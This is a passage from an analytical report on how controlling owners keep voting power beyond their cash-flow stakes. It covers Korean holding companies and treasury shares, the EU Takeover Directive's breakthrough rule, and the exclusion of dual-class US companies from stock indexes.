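In the 45 groups, families owned an average of 47.4% of their holding companies. If a family with that stake keeps only the minimum 30% at both lower links, it controls 30% of the votes in a listed second-tier subsidiary and has a right to 4.3% of its cash flow (0.474 × 0.3 × 0.3). The wedge is almost 26 percentage points, not much less than the 29 points in the loop example at the start of the report, so replacing a loop with a legal holding company structure need not narrow the gap by much. Under the old minimum of 20%, the family's right to cash flow could have been as low as 1.9%.

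In July 2026 the Commission proposed raising the minimum for newly listed subsidiaries from 30% to 50%, according to *Fair Trade Commission Tightens the Reins on Large Groups* (Kim 2026). At 50%, the family in the example would need 11.9% of the cash flow, almost three times as much. The drawback is that a holding company could raise less from outside investors. If it listed a subsidiary worth 10 trillion won, it could sell 5 trillion won of shares instead of 7 trillion. The Commission's chair, Ju Byung-ki, told parliament in October that the change was necessary even if companies found it harder to raise money, according to *Ju Byung-ki: Raise Mandatory Stakes in Listed Subsidiaries to 50%* (Edaily 2026).

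Other regulators are trying to stop new tiers from forming. In July 2026, the Financial Services Commission and the Korea Exchange published draft rules that would let a listed company's subsidiary list only in exceptional cases (Samil PwC, *Duplicate Listing Rules Shift Towards Shareholder Protection*, 2026).

### How treasury shares increased families' control

Families often increased their control during the conversion by using treasury shares, which are shares a company has bought back and kept. A company cannot vote its own shares, but it could gain votes from them by splitting in two.

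Suppose a company has 100 shares. The family owns 20, outsiders own 60, and the company holds 20 in treasury. Treasury shares carry no votes, so the family has 25% of the votes and 25% of the cash flow. The company now splits into a holding company and an operating company, and every old share becomes one share in each. The holding company keeps the 20 treasury shares, which also entitle it to 20 shares in the operating company. It can vote those 20 operating company shares because the two are now separate companies.

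Next, the family exchanges its 20 operating company shares for 20 new shares in the holding company. If the two kinds of share have the same value and no outsider makes the exchange, the family now has 40 of the 100 voting shares in the holding company, which owns 40% of the operating company. The family has increased its votes in both companies from 25% to 40% without spending any money, and its wealth is unchanged. Its cash-flow rights in the operating company have fallen from 25% to 16% (40% of 40%), so the wedge there has grown from zero to 24 percentage points.

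At the end of 2024, the government stopped listed companies from allotting new shares to treasury shares in such a split. In February 2026, parliament required companies to cancel most treasury shares within a year of buying them, or within 18 months of the law taking effect for shares they already held. A company can keep some, for example to pay employees, if its shareholders approve this every year. The Ministry of Justice (2026), announcing the amendment, cited criticism that controllers had used treasury shares to defend or strengthen their control.

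Seo reports that treasury shares still made up 24.6% of SK's shares and 23.6% of those of Lotte's holding company in 2026, although the average across groups had fallen by half a percentage point to 1.9%. Cancelling these shares would not necessarily reduce a controller's power, because treasury shares carry no votes. If a family owns 30 of a company's 100 shares and the company cancels 20 treasury shares, the family's stake rises to 37.5%, but it already had 37.5% of the votes. The family does lose the chance to use the treasury shares later, by splitting the company or selling them to an ally.

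Treasury shares can also help an heir build a stake. Asia Economy reports that Hanwha promised its controller's three sons shares as performance pay, including 239,492 Hanwha shares for the eldest. Such awards can reward good management, but they also let a family acquire votes without buying them.

### Foreign companies and other ways round

The limits on holding companies apply to shares in domestic affiliates. In 2025, the Commission found 32 cases in which a holding company invested in a domestic affiliate through a foreign one. The holding company could not legally have held such a stake directly if the domestic company was not one of its subsidiaries. Families also controlled 384 companies outside their holding company structures. Of these, 26 owned shares in the holding company, with an average stake of almost 10%.

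A count of domestic shareholding loops can miss family control that runs through foreign companies. Lotte had removed all 417 of its loops by the end of 2022, but Asia Economy's *Family Heads Still Maintain Group Control Through Overseas Affiliates* (2023) names it among the groups whose families control important Korean companies through foreign ones. Much of Lotte's ownership runs through Japan, where its chairman, Shin Dong-bin, holds only 2.69% of the parent company, Lotte Holdings, according to Park's *Japan Lotte Holdings, Chairman Shin Dong-bin Holds 2.69%*. In 2026, 22 foreign affiliates of Lotte had stakes in its Korean companies, more than in any other group.

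In January 2025, the metals company Korea Zinc used a foreign subsidiary to create a loop. Its management was fighting its largest shareholder, Young Poong, for control. Young Poong owned about 25% of the company and had the support of the investment firm MBK Partners. Shortly before a shareholder meeting, Korea Zinc's Australian subsidiary bought just over 10% of Young Poong. Under Korea's Commercial Act, if one company and its subsidiaries own more than 10% of another, the second cannot vote its shares in the first. Korea Zinc therefore refused to count Young Poong's votes.

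Korea Zinc's management did not need to vote the shares it had bought, because the loop kept its opponent, Young Poong, from voting. Article 22 bans loops that domestic companies form by buying shares in domestic affiliates, but the buyer was Australian. Young Poong asked the Commission to treat the purchase as a violation of Article 36, which bans attempts to evade the Act. In March 2025 a court rejected Korea Zinc's argument for excluding Young Poong's votes, because the Commercial Act did not cover the buyer's type of company. Korea Zinc then moved the shares to another Australian subsidiary, and later that month the courts let it exclude the votes. The Commission's 2025 list of groups with circular shareholdings did not include this loop.

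New methods keep appearing. In July 2026 the Commission proposed to bar the venture capital arms of holding companies from investing in outside funds that mainly invest in companies the arms may not invest in directly. The same draft, which Asia Economy describes in *Blocking CVC Fund Loophole Investments and SPC Debt Guarantees*, would also ban using shell companies to guarantee an affiliate's debts.

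### Company law as a different lever

Since 2025, Korea has also changed its Commercial Act to give outside shareholders more power over companies, whatever their structure. An amendment in July 2025 made directors owe a duty to shareholders as well as to the company. This matters when affiliates merge, because shareholders who receive too few shares in exchange for their own lose money even if the company itself does not. Elliott feared such a loss at Samsung C&T.

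Further changes took effect in stages between July and September 2026. The Ministry of Justice (2026) lists three main ones. Listed companies must have independent directors. The largest shareholder and its associates can together cast only 3% of the votes when shareholders choose members of the audit committee, which checks the company's accounts and management. Companies with at least 2 trillion won of assets, of which there were 210 at the end of 2025, must allow cumulative voting.

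The 3% limit greatly reduces a controller's power over a few seats. Suppose a family and its affiliates have 40% of the votes and small shareholders have 60%. On an audit committee seat, the family can cast 3 votes to the small shareholders' 60, or 4.8% of the votes that can be cast. It still has 40% on everything else. The company must elect at least two committee members separately from the other directors, so outsiders can win places on the board but usually not a majority.

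Cumulative voting gives each share as many votes as there are seats to fill and lets a shareholder give all of their votes to one candidate. A group of shareholders is certain of a seat if it has more than 1/(*n* + 1) of the votes, where *n* is the number of seats. This threshold is 16.7% with five seats to fill and 33.3% with two, so a controller can weaken the rule by electing a few directors each year instead of the whole board at once.

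These measures reduce what the controller can do with his votes without changing his cash-flow rights. They work even in a group with no circular shareholdings or illegal stakes. But they depend on outside shareholders being willing to propose and vote for candidates, and a controller who elects most of the board can still decide how the company invests.

### Did governance reform achieve little?

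Hamdani and his co-authors think Korea's earlier governance reforms had limited effect. After the 1997 crisis, Korea required large companies to fill half their board seats with independent directors, made it easier for shareholders to sue, and opened the stock market to foreigners. The largest groups grew anyway. Between 2001 and 2017, Samsung's assets grew by 570% and Hyundai Motor's by over 600%, while Korea's GDP grew by about 170%. The ten largest groups had 2.2 times the assets of the next 20 in 2008 and 3.7 times in 2018.

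This is a clear failure if the aim was to reduce the largest families' economic power, but the groups' size is a poor measure of how outside shareholders fared. Foreign investors' share of listed companies rose from 13% in 1996 to 37% in 2006, which suggests they had become less worried about how controllers would treat them, although Korea had also removed barriers to foreign ownership. Groups' debts fell from about 80% of their assets in the mid-1990s to 50% in the early 2000s, but other companies' debts fell too.

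Some evidence also suggests that controllers had fewer opportunities to move profits to companies they owned outright. According to Asia Economy, companies that belonged entirely to the controlling family did 34.6% of their business with the rest of the group in 2015 and 16.3% in 2019. Governance rules should produce this kind of drop, but some families may have sold shares to escape the stricter rules on dealings with family-owned companies, which apply only if the family has a large enough stake. Those sales would change which companies are in the comparison.

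Profits can also move through brand fees. In 2025, the Commission found that these fees were holding companies' largest source of non-dividend income from affiliates, at 1.4 trillion won. A family with 47% of a holding company and a small indirect stake in an affiliate gains if the affiliate overpays the holding company for the brand. It is hard to tell when a fee is too high, because nobody else can buy the right to use the name.

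Hamdani and his co-authors are mistaken about one of their examples of Korea's inconsistent policies. They write that in 2009 Korea abolished its limits on the votes of groups' financial companies, but Article 25 of the current Act still restricts those votes. Korea instead abolished a ceiling that year on how much companies in large groups could invest in other companies.

The reforms of 2025 and 2026 are stronger than the earlier ones because they take votes or treasury shares away from controllers instead of relying mainly on directors whose independence was doubtful. Most Korean companies hold their annual meetings in March, so March 2027 will be the first large test of whether outside shareholders use their new power.

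## Did the EU's breakthrough rule reduce unequal voting rights?

The EU's breakthrough rule, adopted in 2004, did very little to reduce unequal voting rights, because EU governments made it optional and nearly all of them declined to impose it. The rule takes away a controller's extra votes when an outsider bids for the company, whereas Korea's 3% limit takes away most of a controller's votes on a few board seats. The EU has since changed direction and now requires its members to let some newly listed companies issue shares with extra votes.

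### What happens during a bid

The breakthrough rule is Article 11 of the EU's Takeover Directive (*Directive 2004/25/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2004). The Directive covers companies whose voting shares trade on a regulated market, the EU's term for a main stock exchange. Article 11 has no effect until someone makes a public bid for the company.

While the bid is open, shareholders can sell to the bidder even if the company's articles of association (its charter) restrict sales, for example by requiring the board's consent. The rule also overrides restrictions in contracts between shareholders, but only in contracts made after the EU adopted the Directive, so older family pacts are exempt.

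Under Article 9, the board neutrality rule, a board that wants to fight the bid, perhaps by issuing new shares to a friendly investor, first needs approval from a shareholder meeting. Article 11 gives every share one vote at that meeting and suspends any cap on how many votes one shareholder can cast. A founder therefore can't use his extra votes to approve a defence. If neither the state nor the company applies Article 9, the board may not need to hold such a meeting, and this part of the breakthrough rule has little effect.

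The strongest part of the rule applies if the bidder ends up with at least 75% of the capital that carries votes. The bidder can then call a shareholder meeting at two weeks' notice to change the articles or replace the board. Nobody can use special rights in the articles to appoint or remove directors. Multiple-vote shares are limited to one vote each only at the first such meeting, so the bidder has to use it to abolish them or install a new board.

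### A founder with 10% and a founder with 26%

In the dual-class company from the start of the report, the founder has 52.6% of the votes through ten shares with ten votes each, and the public owns 90 ordinary shares with one vote each. A bidder offers to buy every share, and the founder refuses to sell.

Suppose a company has 100 shares, of which the founder holds ten with ten votes each and the public holds 90 with one vote each. If the owners of 75 public shares accept a takeover bid, the bidder has 75% of the capital but only 39.5% of the votes. Normally, the founder would still choose the board. Under Article 11 of the EU's Takeover Directive, the bidder can call a meeting at which every share has one vote, giving the bidder 75 votes and the founder ten. The bidder can then dismiss the directors and turn the founder's shares into ordinary ones.

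If the founder owns 26 ten-vote shares and the public owns 74 ordinary ones, a bidder who buys every public share still has only 74% of the capital, so it can't call the meeting.

| | Founder with 10% of the capital | Founder with 26% of the capital |
|---|---|---|
| His votes at an ordinary meeting | 52.6% | 77.8% |
| His votes at a meeting on defences | 10% | 26% |
| Most capital a bidder can buy without him | 90% | 74% |
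| Can the bidder override his extra votes? | Yes, with 75 of the 90 public shares | No |

A founder with more than a quarter of the voting capital can therefore keep control, however much the bidder offers the other shareholders. For a founder with ten-vote shares, the rule in effect raises the minimum ownership needed for control from 9.1% to just over 25%.

The minimum stake can be lower in practice because some shareholders never respond to a bid. If the owners of a tenth of the public shares don't respond, a founder is safe with more than 16.7%. The 75% threshold also excludes non-voting shares. If half of a company's capital has no votes, a founder with 26% of the voting capital is safe while owning only 13% of the total.

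This minimum applies only when there is a takeover bid. At other times, the founder who owns 10% of the company keeps his extra votes at annual meetings. The rule makes his control less secure, but it narrows the gap between his votes and his ownership only if a bid succeeds or the fear of one leads him to buy more shares.

### Paying for lost votes

Holders who lose rights under Article 11 are entitled to "equitable compensation" on terms that each state sets. The bidder must disclose in its offer document how much it will pay and how it calculated the amount.

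The strength of the breakthrough rule depends largely on how much a bidder must compensate shareholders who lose control. Suppose control gives a founder private benefits worth €80 million, and a bidder could raise the company's value by €50 million. If the bidder must cover the founder's whole loss, the bid isn't worth making. If it must pay only €20 million, the bid can go ahead, but the founder is left €60 million worse off. If full compensation is required, the rule gives the bidder little advantage over negotiating with the founder, except that he can't hold out for more. But if compensation is set low, people can object that the state is taking his property.

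The Directive also exempts some arrangements. Limits on voting remain in force if shareholders receive a specific financial advantage in return, such as a higher dividend. The Directive also exempts cooperatives, as well as special rights that governments hold in companies, if these rights comply with the EU treaties.

### How the rule became optional

An earlier version of the Directive, which contained the board neutrality rule but no breakthrough rule, failed in the European Parliament in July 2001 on a 273–273 tie. German companies had lobbied hard against it after the British company Vodafone took over Germany's Mannesmann in a bid that began as hostile. One complaint was that the law would stop boards from defending their companies without creating equal conditions for takeovers elsewhere.

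The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, then asked seven company law experts for advice. Clarke and Skog (2024), in *The Genesis of the Takeover Directive*, describe the bargaining that followed, some of which they witnessed. In January 2002, the experts recommended that control be proportionate to economic risk, at least during takeovers. They proposed a breakthrough rule with a threshold of at most 75% of the "risk-bearing" capital. The final text used voting capital, a narrower measure.

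The Commission's weaker proposal of October 2002 overrode voting caps but not multiple-vote shares. Sweden, Finland and Denmark, where many listed companies had such shares, argued that no data showed the shares prevented takeovers, and the Commission accepted this. It also feared that some countries would have to amend their constitutions before they could take votes away from shareholders.

Germany wanted the rule to cover multiple-vote shares, which it had already abolished at home. In February 2003, the press reported that Britain had agreed to support Germany on this in return for German help blocking a law on temporary workers. The next month, Greece, which was chairing the negotiations between governments, proposed a text that covered these shares and defined them as shares in "a distinct and separate class". This definition left out French loyalty shares, which carry double votes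 once a shareholder has held them for long enough, and France dropped its opposition.

Sweden and its neighbours strongly objected to the new text. They made four main arguments:

- Companies should be free to choose their own financial structure.
- Investors would not know what a high-vote share was worth if a bid could cancel its votes, so companies would find it harder to raise money.
- The rule would interfere with property rights and lead to disputes over compensation.
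- It would entrench managers instead of making them easier to remove.

The last argument makes sense if a controlling owner supervises managers more closely than thousands of small shareholders would. But it leaves open who would remove a controller who ran the company badly himself.

In May 2003, Portugal suggested letting states and companies choose whether to apply the rules. Greece, which held the chair, refused to put this to the other governments because it would defeat the purpose of the Directive. Italy took over the chair in July and proposed a simpler version of Portugal's suggestion in November, which the governments accepted. Sweden secured a clause requiring a review after five years. The Parliament approved the compromise by 321 votes to 219.

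### The options in Article 12

Article 12 lets a state decide not to impose the breakthrough rule, the board neutrality rule or both. A state that does so must still allow each company to adopt them voluntarily and to reverse that choice later.

A company needs the same majority to opt in as to amend its articles, often two-thirds or three-quarters. The founder's extra votes count in full because no bid is under way. In the example above, the founder has 10% of the capital but 52.6% of the votes, so he can block the change even if every other shareholder supports it. Companies with the widest gaps between control and ownership are therefore among the least likely to opt in.

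A state can also allow "reciprocity", which lets a company that applies the rule drop it against a bidder that doesn't. The company's shareholders must have authorised this within the 18 months before the bid. Supporters hoped that reciprocity would encourage companies to open themselves to takeovers, because bidders who were themselves protected could not use the rule against them. But when hardly any company applies the breakthrough rule, a company with reciprocity can drop it against almost any bidder.

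### Who adopted the rule?

Counts of the states that imposed the breakthrough rule differ slightly. *The Takeover Directive as a Protectionist Tool?* (Davies, Schuster and van de Walle de Ghelcke, 2010) lists Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The European Commission's *Application of Directive 2004/25/EC on takeover bids* (2012) leaves out Bulgaria. *The Defensive Measures Provisions of the Takeover Directive* (Davies and Pietrancosta, 2024) calls the rule a "complete failure" and reports that no state seems to have adopted it entirely. It may apply a stricter test, but it doesn't explain the difference. On any of these counts, the rule never applied in a large European economy with many dual-class companies, except perhaps briefly in Italy, which changed its version several times in the first few years.

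Roth, Hopt and Opalski (2024) report in *Basic Issues Surrounding the TOD's Transposition* that a growing number of states later changed their initial choice on the breakthrough rule. Article 12 sets no deadline for opting out, so a state that imposes the rule can drop it whenever a takeover becomes politically awkward. Controllers therefore have reason to wait instead of giving up their extra votes.

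Some states have narrower rules. Spain lifts a company's voting cap once a bidder has 70%. France suspends caps at the first meeting after a successful bid if the bidder's stake reaches a threshold, which can be set no higher than 75%. These rules help a bidder use the votes it has bought, but they don't take extra votes away from a founder.

As of 2010, no company appeared to have opted into the breakthrough rule, and the Commission's 2012 review found no sign that shareholders had pushed companies to do so. There seems to be no published record of a bidder using the rule to override a controller's extra votes.

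More countries imposed the board neutrality rule than the breakthrough rule. Davies and colleagues compared the law in all 27 member states before and after the Directive, and found that 19 had made board neutrality compulsory, five of them with a reciprocity exemption. But many already had such a rule before the Directive, and some weakened it when the Directive allowed them to. Davies and colleagues conclude that the Directive probably made takeovers harder overall, and they see signs that governments wanted to protect national companies.

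Britain's choice not to impose the breakthrough rule is more surprising, because it had required board neutrality for decades. A board that can't defend the company once a bid arrives has more reason to set up defences beforehand. Davies and Pietrancosta note that few British companies did so, usually explained by large investors' reluctance to buy shares in companies that did. Britain may therefore have needed the rule less than countries where investors accepted unequal votes.

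### Why the Commission gave up

In February 2007, the European Commission warned in *Corporate governance*, a press release on its first review of the Directive, that the options could create new barriers to takeovers. The Commission promised to examine why governments were so reluctant, and raised the possibility of revising the Directive early.

Later that year, the Commission considered requiring one vote per share in all listed companies at all times. It dropped the idea because nobody had clearly shown that it would bring benefits.

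By 2012 the Commission had little interest in revisiting the breakthrough rule. In its review, it acknowledged that the rule "was not so successful", but the companies, investors and others it surveyed thought bidders had enough ways to overcome defences without it. According to the European Parliament's summary, the review found that states' failure to apply the optional rules had not been a major obstacle to bids. This is weak evidence that the rule was unnecessary, because there were few bids of any kind after the financial crisis, and a count of bids omits those that were never made because a founder was certain to refuse.

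### How many controllers were at risk?

Even a compulsory rule would have left most controlling owners in place. In *The impact of a Break-Through rule on European firms*, Bennedsen and Nielsen applied a 75% threshold to 1,035 European companies with dual-class shares. The controlling owners would directly lose control in 3–5% of these companies and would probably lose it in another 11–17%. The two groups together make up about 145 to 230 companies. The risk was highest in Germany, Italy and Scandinavia, which helps to explain why Sweden and its neighbours fought the rule hard.

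A separate estimate for Denmark by Bennedsen, Dam and colleagues was somewhat higher. Controllers were likely to lose control of 11 to 23 (16–33%) of the 70 Danish companies that had dual-class shares in 2001.

These estimates include every controller who would be exposed to a bid, however unlikely a bid was. Hostile bids are rare in much of Europe. Davies and his co-authors cite a count of 130 hostile bids between 1993 and 2001, 80 of them for British or Irish companies. Seventeen of the 29 countries in that count had none. A founder in one of those countries might reasonably ignore a rule that affects him only if someone makes a hostile bid.

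Another reason so few companies would have been affected is that most controllers already owned a large share of the capital. Like the controllers of the American dual-class firms that Bebchuk and Kastiel studied, many owned far more than they needed to keep control. The rule would have put pressure on those with the smallest stakes, who have the strongest incentive to take value from other shareholders. So it could have done more good than one would expect from the share of companies affected.

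### Should the rule have been compulsory?

The main argument for a compulsory rule is that it would let the people who supplied most of the capital replace a bad controller. A founder with 10% of the capital but enough votes to keep control can reject a bid that the owners of the other 90% want to accept, and he may do so to keep the private benefits he gets from control. The rule would remove that veto without forbidding extra votes. A founder who ran the company well would be at little risk of losing control, because his shareholders would be less likely to sell.

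The breakthrough rule was also politically modest. It concentrated on control that came from devices such as extra votes and left alone control that rested on a proportionate investment. Davies and Pietrancosta doubt that EU lawmakers had the legitimacy to break up that latter kind of control.

Coates (2003), writing while governments were still negotiating, argued that the rule was not clearly better than the existing position, either politically or economically. One reason for doubt is the 75% threshold, under which a founder with 24% could lose control in a single bid while one with 26% would be safe. Some founders would therefore buy a few more shares, which would narrow the gap between their control and their ownership. Others might refuse to issue new shares, even to fund a good investment, because this would take them below 25%. Bennedsen and Nielsen found that the rule would also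 limit how many new shares some companies could sell to outsiders without putting control at risk.

A more serious problem is that the rule doesn't cover pyramids, so controllers could respond by moving their shares into a holding company. Suppose the founder with ten ten-vote shares puts them into a new company, and outside investors give it enough money to buy another 16 ordinary shares. The holding company now owns 26% of the firm's capital, so no bidder can reach 75% without its consent. The founder contributed 10 of its 26 shares in the firm, so he owns 38.5% of the holding company, which is usually enough to control it if the other owners are dispersed. The rule would then have widened the gap between his votes and his cash-flow rights, because he still has a right to 10% of the firm's cash flow but now commands 61.1% of its votes instead of 52.6%.

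Nobody has been able to test this prediction, because no country with many dual-class companies kept the rule for long. Pyramids were available as an alternative. A study for the Commission's 2012 review found them in 18.1% of listed companies in the countries it covered, and cross-shareholdings in 3.5%. The study described both as weak defences against takeovers. That may be true where the stakes in the chain are small, but not where the controller owns more than a quarter at every level.

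In Italy, pyramids had already become less common by 2006, and controllers later turned to loyalty shares. At the end of 2023, about a third of Italian listed companies (73) had loyalty shares, while only six had dual-class shares. In France, the share of large listed companies with double votes rose from 58.5% in 2007 to 73.5% in 2020, helped by a 2014 law that made double votes the default for shares held for two years. In Belgium, according to research cited by Davies and Pietrancosta, most of the companies that adopted loyalty shares already had a controlling or large shareholder.

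The breakthrough rule's definition of multiple-vote shares excludes loyalty shares. A compulsory rule would therefore have needed to cover loyalty shares and pyramids as well, or it would have given controllers a reason to switch to them.

### Germany's ban and its reversal

Germany went much further than the breakthrough rule when it abolished multiple-vote shares in 1998, because the ban applied at every shareholder meeting, whether or not there was a bid. Existing extra votes expired in June 2003 unless the other shareholders agreed by a three-quarters majority to keep them, and companies had to compensate the holders for the votes they lost.

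Germany's abolition of multiple-vote shares had a limited effect on the gap between control and ownership. Companies had needed official permission to create these shares since 1937, so there were relatively few to abolish. German law also continued to allow non-voting shares for up to half of a company's capital, so a shareholder could still control a company by owning 25% of its capital, almost the same minimum as under the breakthrough rule.

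In December 2023, Germany allowed multiple-vote shares again to encourage more young companies to list. A share can carry up to ten votes, which lowers the minimum stake needed for control to 9.1% of the company's capital. If a company also issues the maximum number of non-voting shares, the minimum could be about 4.5%. In a listed company, the extra votes end when the holder transfers the shares or ten years after listing, whichever comes first, though shareholders can extend the ten-year limit once by up to ten years.

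### From suspending extra votes to requiring them

The Commission changed its position for similar reasons. In December 2022, it proposed that every member state should let companies issue multiple-vote shares when they join a growth market, a trading venue for smaller companies. It hoped founders would be more willing to list if they could raise money without losing control. Davies and Pietrancosta link this change to a broader loss of faith in takeovers after the financial crisis, as governments worried more about foreign control and short-term pressure from investors.

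The EU adopted the new directive in October 2024. It covers companies that first list on a multilateral trading facility, a category that includes growth markets but not the main exchanges. States must protect other shareholders by capping the number of votes per share, by requiring certain major decisions to win a large majority of the capital as well as of the votes, or both. The directive sets no maximum ratio, and states can choose whether to make extra votes expire.

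The breakthrough rule generally can't limit these new wedges, even in a state that imposes it, because the Takeover Directive covers only companies on regulated markets. A company that later moves to a main exchange would come under the directive, but its founder would still be safe from a breakthrough in most of the EU.

States have until 5 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law, and it is too early to say how many will meet it. Several large countries, including Germany, changed their laws before they had to. Italy raised its maximum from three votes per share to ten in March 2024, and France allowed newly listing companies to create multiple-vote shares that June.

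Allowing multiple-vote shares may not lead many companies to use them. The Nordic countries have long allowed them, yet newly listed companies there used them less and less in the decade to 2024, especially in Sweden. Sweden's stock market was strong during this decline, and the companies seem to have chosen the voting structures that investors expected.

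## Did exclusion from stock indexes discourage dual-class shares?

Most investors who dislike shares with unequal votes can avoid them, but a fund that copies a stock index has to buy whatever the index contains. In 2017, large American investors asked the firms that compile indexes to exclude companies with such shares. Two of the three biggest firms, S&P Dow Jones Indices and FTSE Russell, adopted some version of this exclusion. The proportion of newly listed American companies with dual-class shares has risen since then, and S&P dropped its rule, the stricter of the two, after less than six years.

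### The New York Stock Exchange's earlier rule

American companies began to issue non-voting common stock in 1898, and a wave of such issues in the 1920s drew loud criticism from academics. By 1926 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) refused to list such stock, according to a history by Howell summarised in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026). The exchange generally required one vote per share until 1984, according to *Regulation by Indexation* (Winden, 2024).

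The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) rule against unequal votes depended on companies wanting an NYSE listing more than they wanted such votes. Two rivals, the American Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which ran Nasdaq, allowed unequal votes. During the takeover wave of the 1980s, managers of listed companies wanted extra votes to defend against hostile bidders. Their companies could move to a rival to get them, so the NYSE relaxed its rule.

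The SEC then tried to set one standard for every exchange. Its Rule 19c-4 of 1988 barred exchanges from listing companies that reduced their existing shareholders' voting rights. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1990, ruling that the SEC had no power to decide how companies divide votes among shareholders. In 1994 the exchanges agreed on a similar policy, which still applies. It allows a company to go public with unequal votes but not to reduce existing shareholders' votes once listed. A founder who might want extra votes later therefore has to create them before listing.

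In *Dual-Class Shares and Firm Valuation* (2022), Lel, Netter and colleagues studied share prices around 13 decisions by the exchanges, the SEC, Congress and the courts during this episode. Companies on the two rival exchanges gained 3.9% on average from events that made equal votes more likely, while NYSE companies lost 0.8% from events that made unequal votes more likely. Investors seem to have preferred equal votes, though less so at companies that spent heavily on research. The paper overstates Rule 19c-4 by describing it as requiring one vote per share at every listed company.

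The same study found less favourable effects in the long run. Companies on the rival exchanges, which eventually restricted unequal votes, cut their research spending by 12.5% compared with similar NYSE companies, and their value also fell. I find this result less convincing than the one about share prices. The study counts the years from 1984 as the period after the change, although the rivals did not impose their limits until later. Few companies had dual-class shares at the time, so I doubt that losing the option could have cut the average company's research spending by 12.5%.

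### How exclusion should work

A company may have to sell its shares for less if index funds don't buy them, so a founder has to weigh his extra votes against the lower price. Winden reports that funds tracking the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, held $5.4 trillion at the end of 2020, and that investors measured the performance of another $8 trillion of actively managed money against it. Index funds owned 18% of the American stock market at the end of 2022. The share is about a third by an estimate that includes other investors who copy indexes.

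But investors who don't track indexes own most of the market, and they can buy the shares that index funds don't. If many of them see one company's shares as a good substitute for another's, a small discount will attract enough buyers.

*Corporate Governance by Index Exclusion* (Hirst and Kastiel 2019) adds several reasons why a founder would care less about exclusion than one might expect. A committee chooses the members of an index like the S&P 500, so a company usually joins years after listing, if at all. After listing, the founder shares the cost of exclusion with all the other shareholders but keeps the benefits of control to himself. He can also list with extra votes and give them up once the company is otherwise ready to join.

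Suppose joining the index would raise the value of a $10 billion company by 4%, or $400 million. If the company has an even chance of joining in five years, that chance is worth about $136 million today at a discount rate of 8%. A founder with 20% of the shares would lose about $27 million by giving up that chance, so he will keep his extra votes if they are worth more to him than that.

### The decisions of 2017 and 2018

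In March 2017 Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, went public at a valuation of $24 billion, selling shares with no votes. Investors complained that index funds would have to buy the shares. They saw little hope of help from the exchanges, which still competed for listings, or from the SEC, which was limited by the 1990 ruling. So they turned to the index providers, which began consulting their clients.

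FTSE Russell decided in July 2017 that companies from developed markets must have at least 5% of their votes in public hands to join its main indexes. The rule applied to new listings from September. Companies already in the indexes had five years to comply, according to Fox Business' *S&P Dow Jones Indices Crack Down On Multi-class Share Structures* (2017).

S&P went further and on 31 July stopped admitting companies with more than one class of shares to the S&P Composite 1500, which includes the S&P 500. Existing members such as Facebook and Google could stay indefinitely. S&P kept multi-class companies in its Total Market Index, so funds that tracked the whole market still bought them.

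The S&P rule even covered companies whose investors had equal votes, as the lawyers Golden, Kaufman and colleagues point out in *S&P Dow Jones Reverses Course on Index Eligibility for Multiple Share Class*. In an UP-C structure, the original owners keep their economic stake in a partnership below the listed company, usually for tax reasons, and hold a second class of shares with votes that match that stake. S&P therefore excluded some companies with no gap between votes and ownership, while Facebook and Google, which had such a gap, stayed in the index.

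MSCI, the third large provider, deliberated for 18 months. From November 2017 it kept new multi-class companies out of its indexes while it consulted. In January 2018 it proposed to include them at a lower weight that reflected the votes attached to their public shares. This would have rewarded founders for any reduction in their extra votes, with no threshold to meet. But in October 2018 MSCI decided to include the companies at full weight, because it thought an index should show everything investors can buy. It created separate vote-weighted indexes for clients who wanted them.

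Some of the investors the exclusions were meant to protect also disliked them. BlackRock, one of the largest managers of index funds, objected in November 2017 to governance-based exclusions from broad indexes, as JD Supra's *Continued Discussion on the Treatment of Companies with Multi-Class Shares by Major* reports.

### What the 5% rule allows

Suppose the public owns a fraction *p* of a company's shares, with one vote each, and insiders own the rest, with *k* votes each. The public's share of the votes is *p*/(*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)). The table applies FTSE Russell's threshold to five invented companies.

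| Insiders' share of the equity | Votes per insider share | Public's share of the votes | Insiders' wedge | Meets the 5% rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 9.1% | 41 points | Yes |
| 50% | 20 | 4.8% | 45 points | No |
| 80% | 10 | 2.4% | 18 points | No |
| 10% | 10 | 47.4% | 43 points | Yes |
| 10% | 100 | 8.3% | 82 points | Yes |

The company with the widest wedge passes and the one with the narrowest fails because the rule measures only the public's share of the votes. That share can be small simply because insiders own most of the stock. A company with one vote per share would also fail if it sold only 4% of its shares to the public.

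The rule sets no minimum ownership for control either. A founder needs only half the votes to control a company, which leaves the public with ten times the 5% that FTSE Russell requires. If his shares carried 1,000 votes each and the public's carried one, he could hold half the votes with about 0.1% of the equity. So the rule excludes companies like Snap, whose public shareholders have no votes, but it does almost nothing to stop founders from using tiny stakes to control companies.

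S&P's rule was much stronger on this measure. A founder who wanted his company to join the S&P 500 had to own half of the shares to be sure of control, instead of the 9.1% he would have needed with ten-vote shares. He could still have used a pyramid of companies, each with one class of shares.

### Dual-class listings before and after 2017

The finance professor Jay Ritter has compiled the longest record of American initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies first sell shares to the public. In *Initial Public Offerings* (2026), he counts a company as dual-class if it has two or more classes of shares.

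| Year | Dual-class IPOs | All IPOs | Dual-class share of all IPOs | Of technology IPOs | Of other IPOs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 21 | 206 | 10.2% | 5.7% | 11.8% |
| 2015 | 22 | 118 | 18.6% | 36.8% | 10.0% |
| 2016 | 9 | 75 | 12.0% | 23.8% | 7.4% |
| 2017 | 30 | 106 | 28.3% | 43.3% | 22.4% |
| 2018 | 27 | 134 | 20.1% | 35.9% | 13.7% |
| 2019 | 26 | 113 | 23.0% | 35.1% | 17.1% |
| 2020 | 33 | 165 | 20.0% | 41.3% | 11.8% |
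| 2021 | 103 | 311 | 33.1% | 46.3% | 24.7% |
| 2022 | 8 | 38 | 21.1% | 50.0% | 15.6% |
| 2023 | 14 | 54 | 25.9% | 44.4% | 22.2% |
| 2024 | 16 | 72 | 22.2% | 42.9% | 17.2% |
| 2025 | 37 | 90 | 41.1% | 48.4% | 37.3% |

Dual-class companies made up 14.6% of IPOs in the five years before 2017 and 25.9% in the five full years of S&P's ban, from 2018 to 2022. Their share rose much more steeply in technology, from 16.8% to 42.2%, than in other industries, where it rose from 13.7% to 18.0%.

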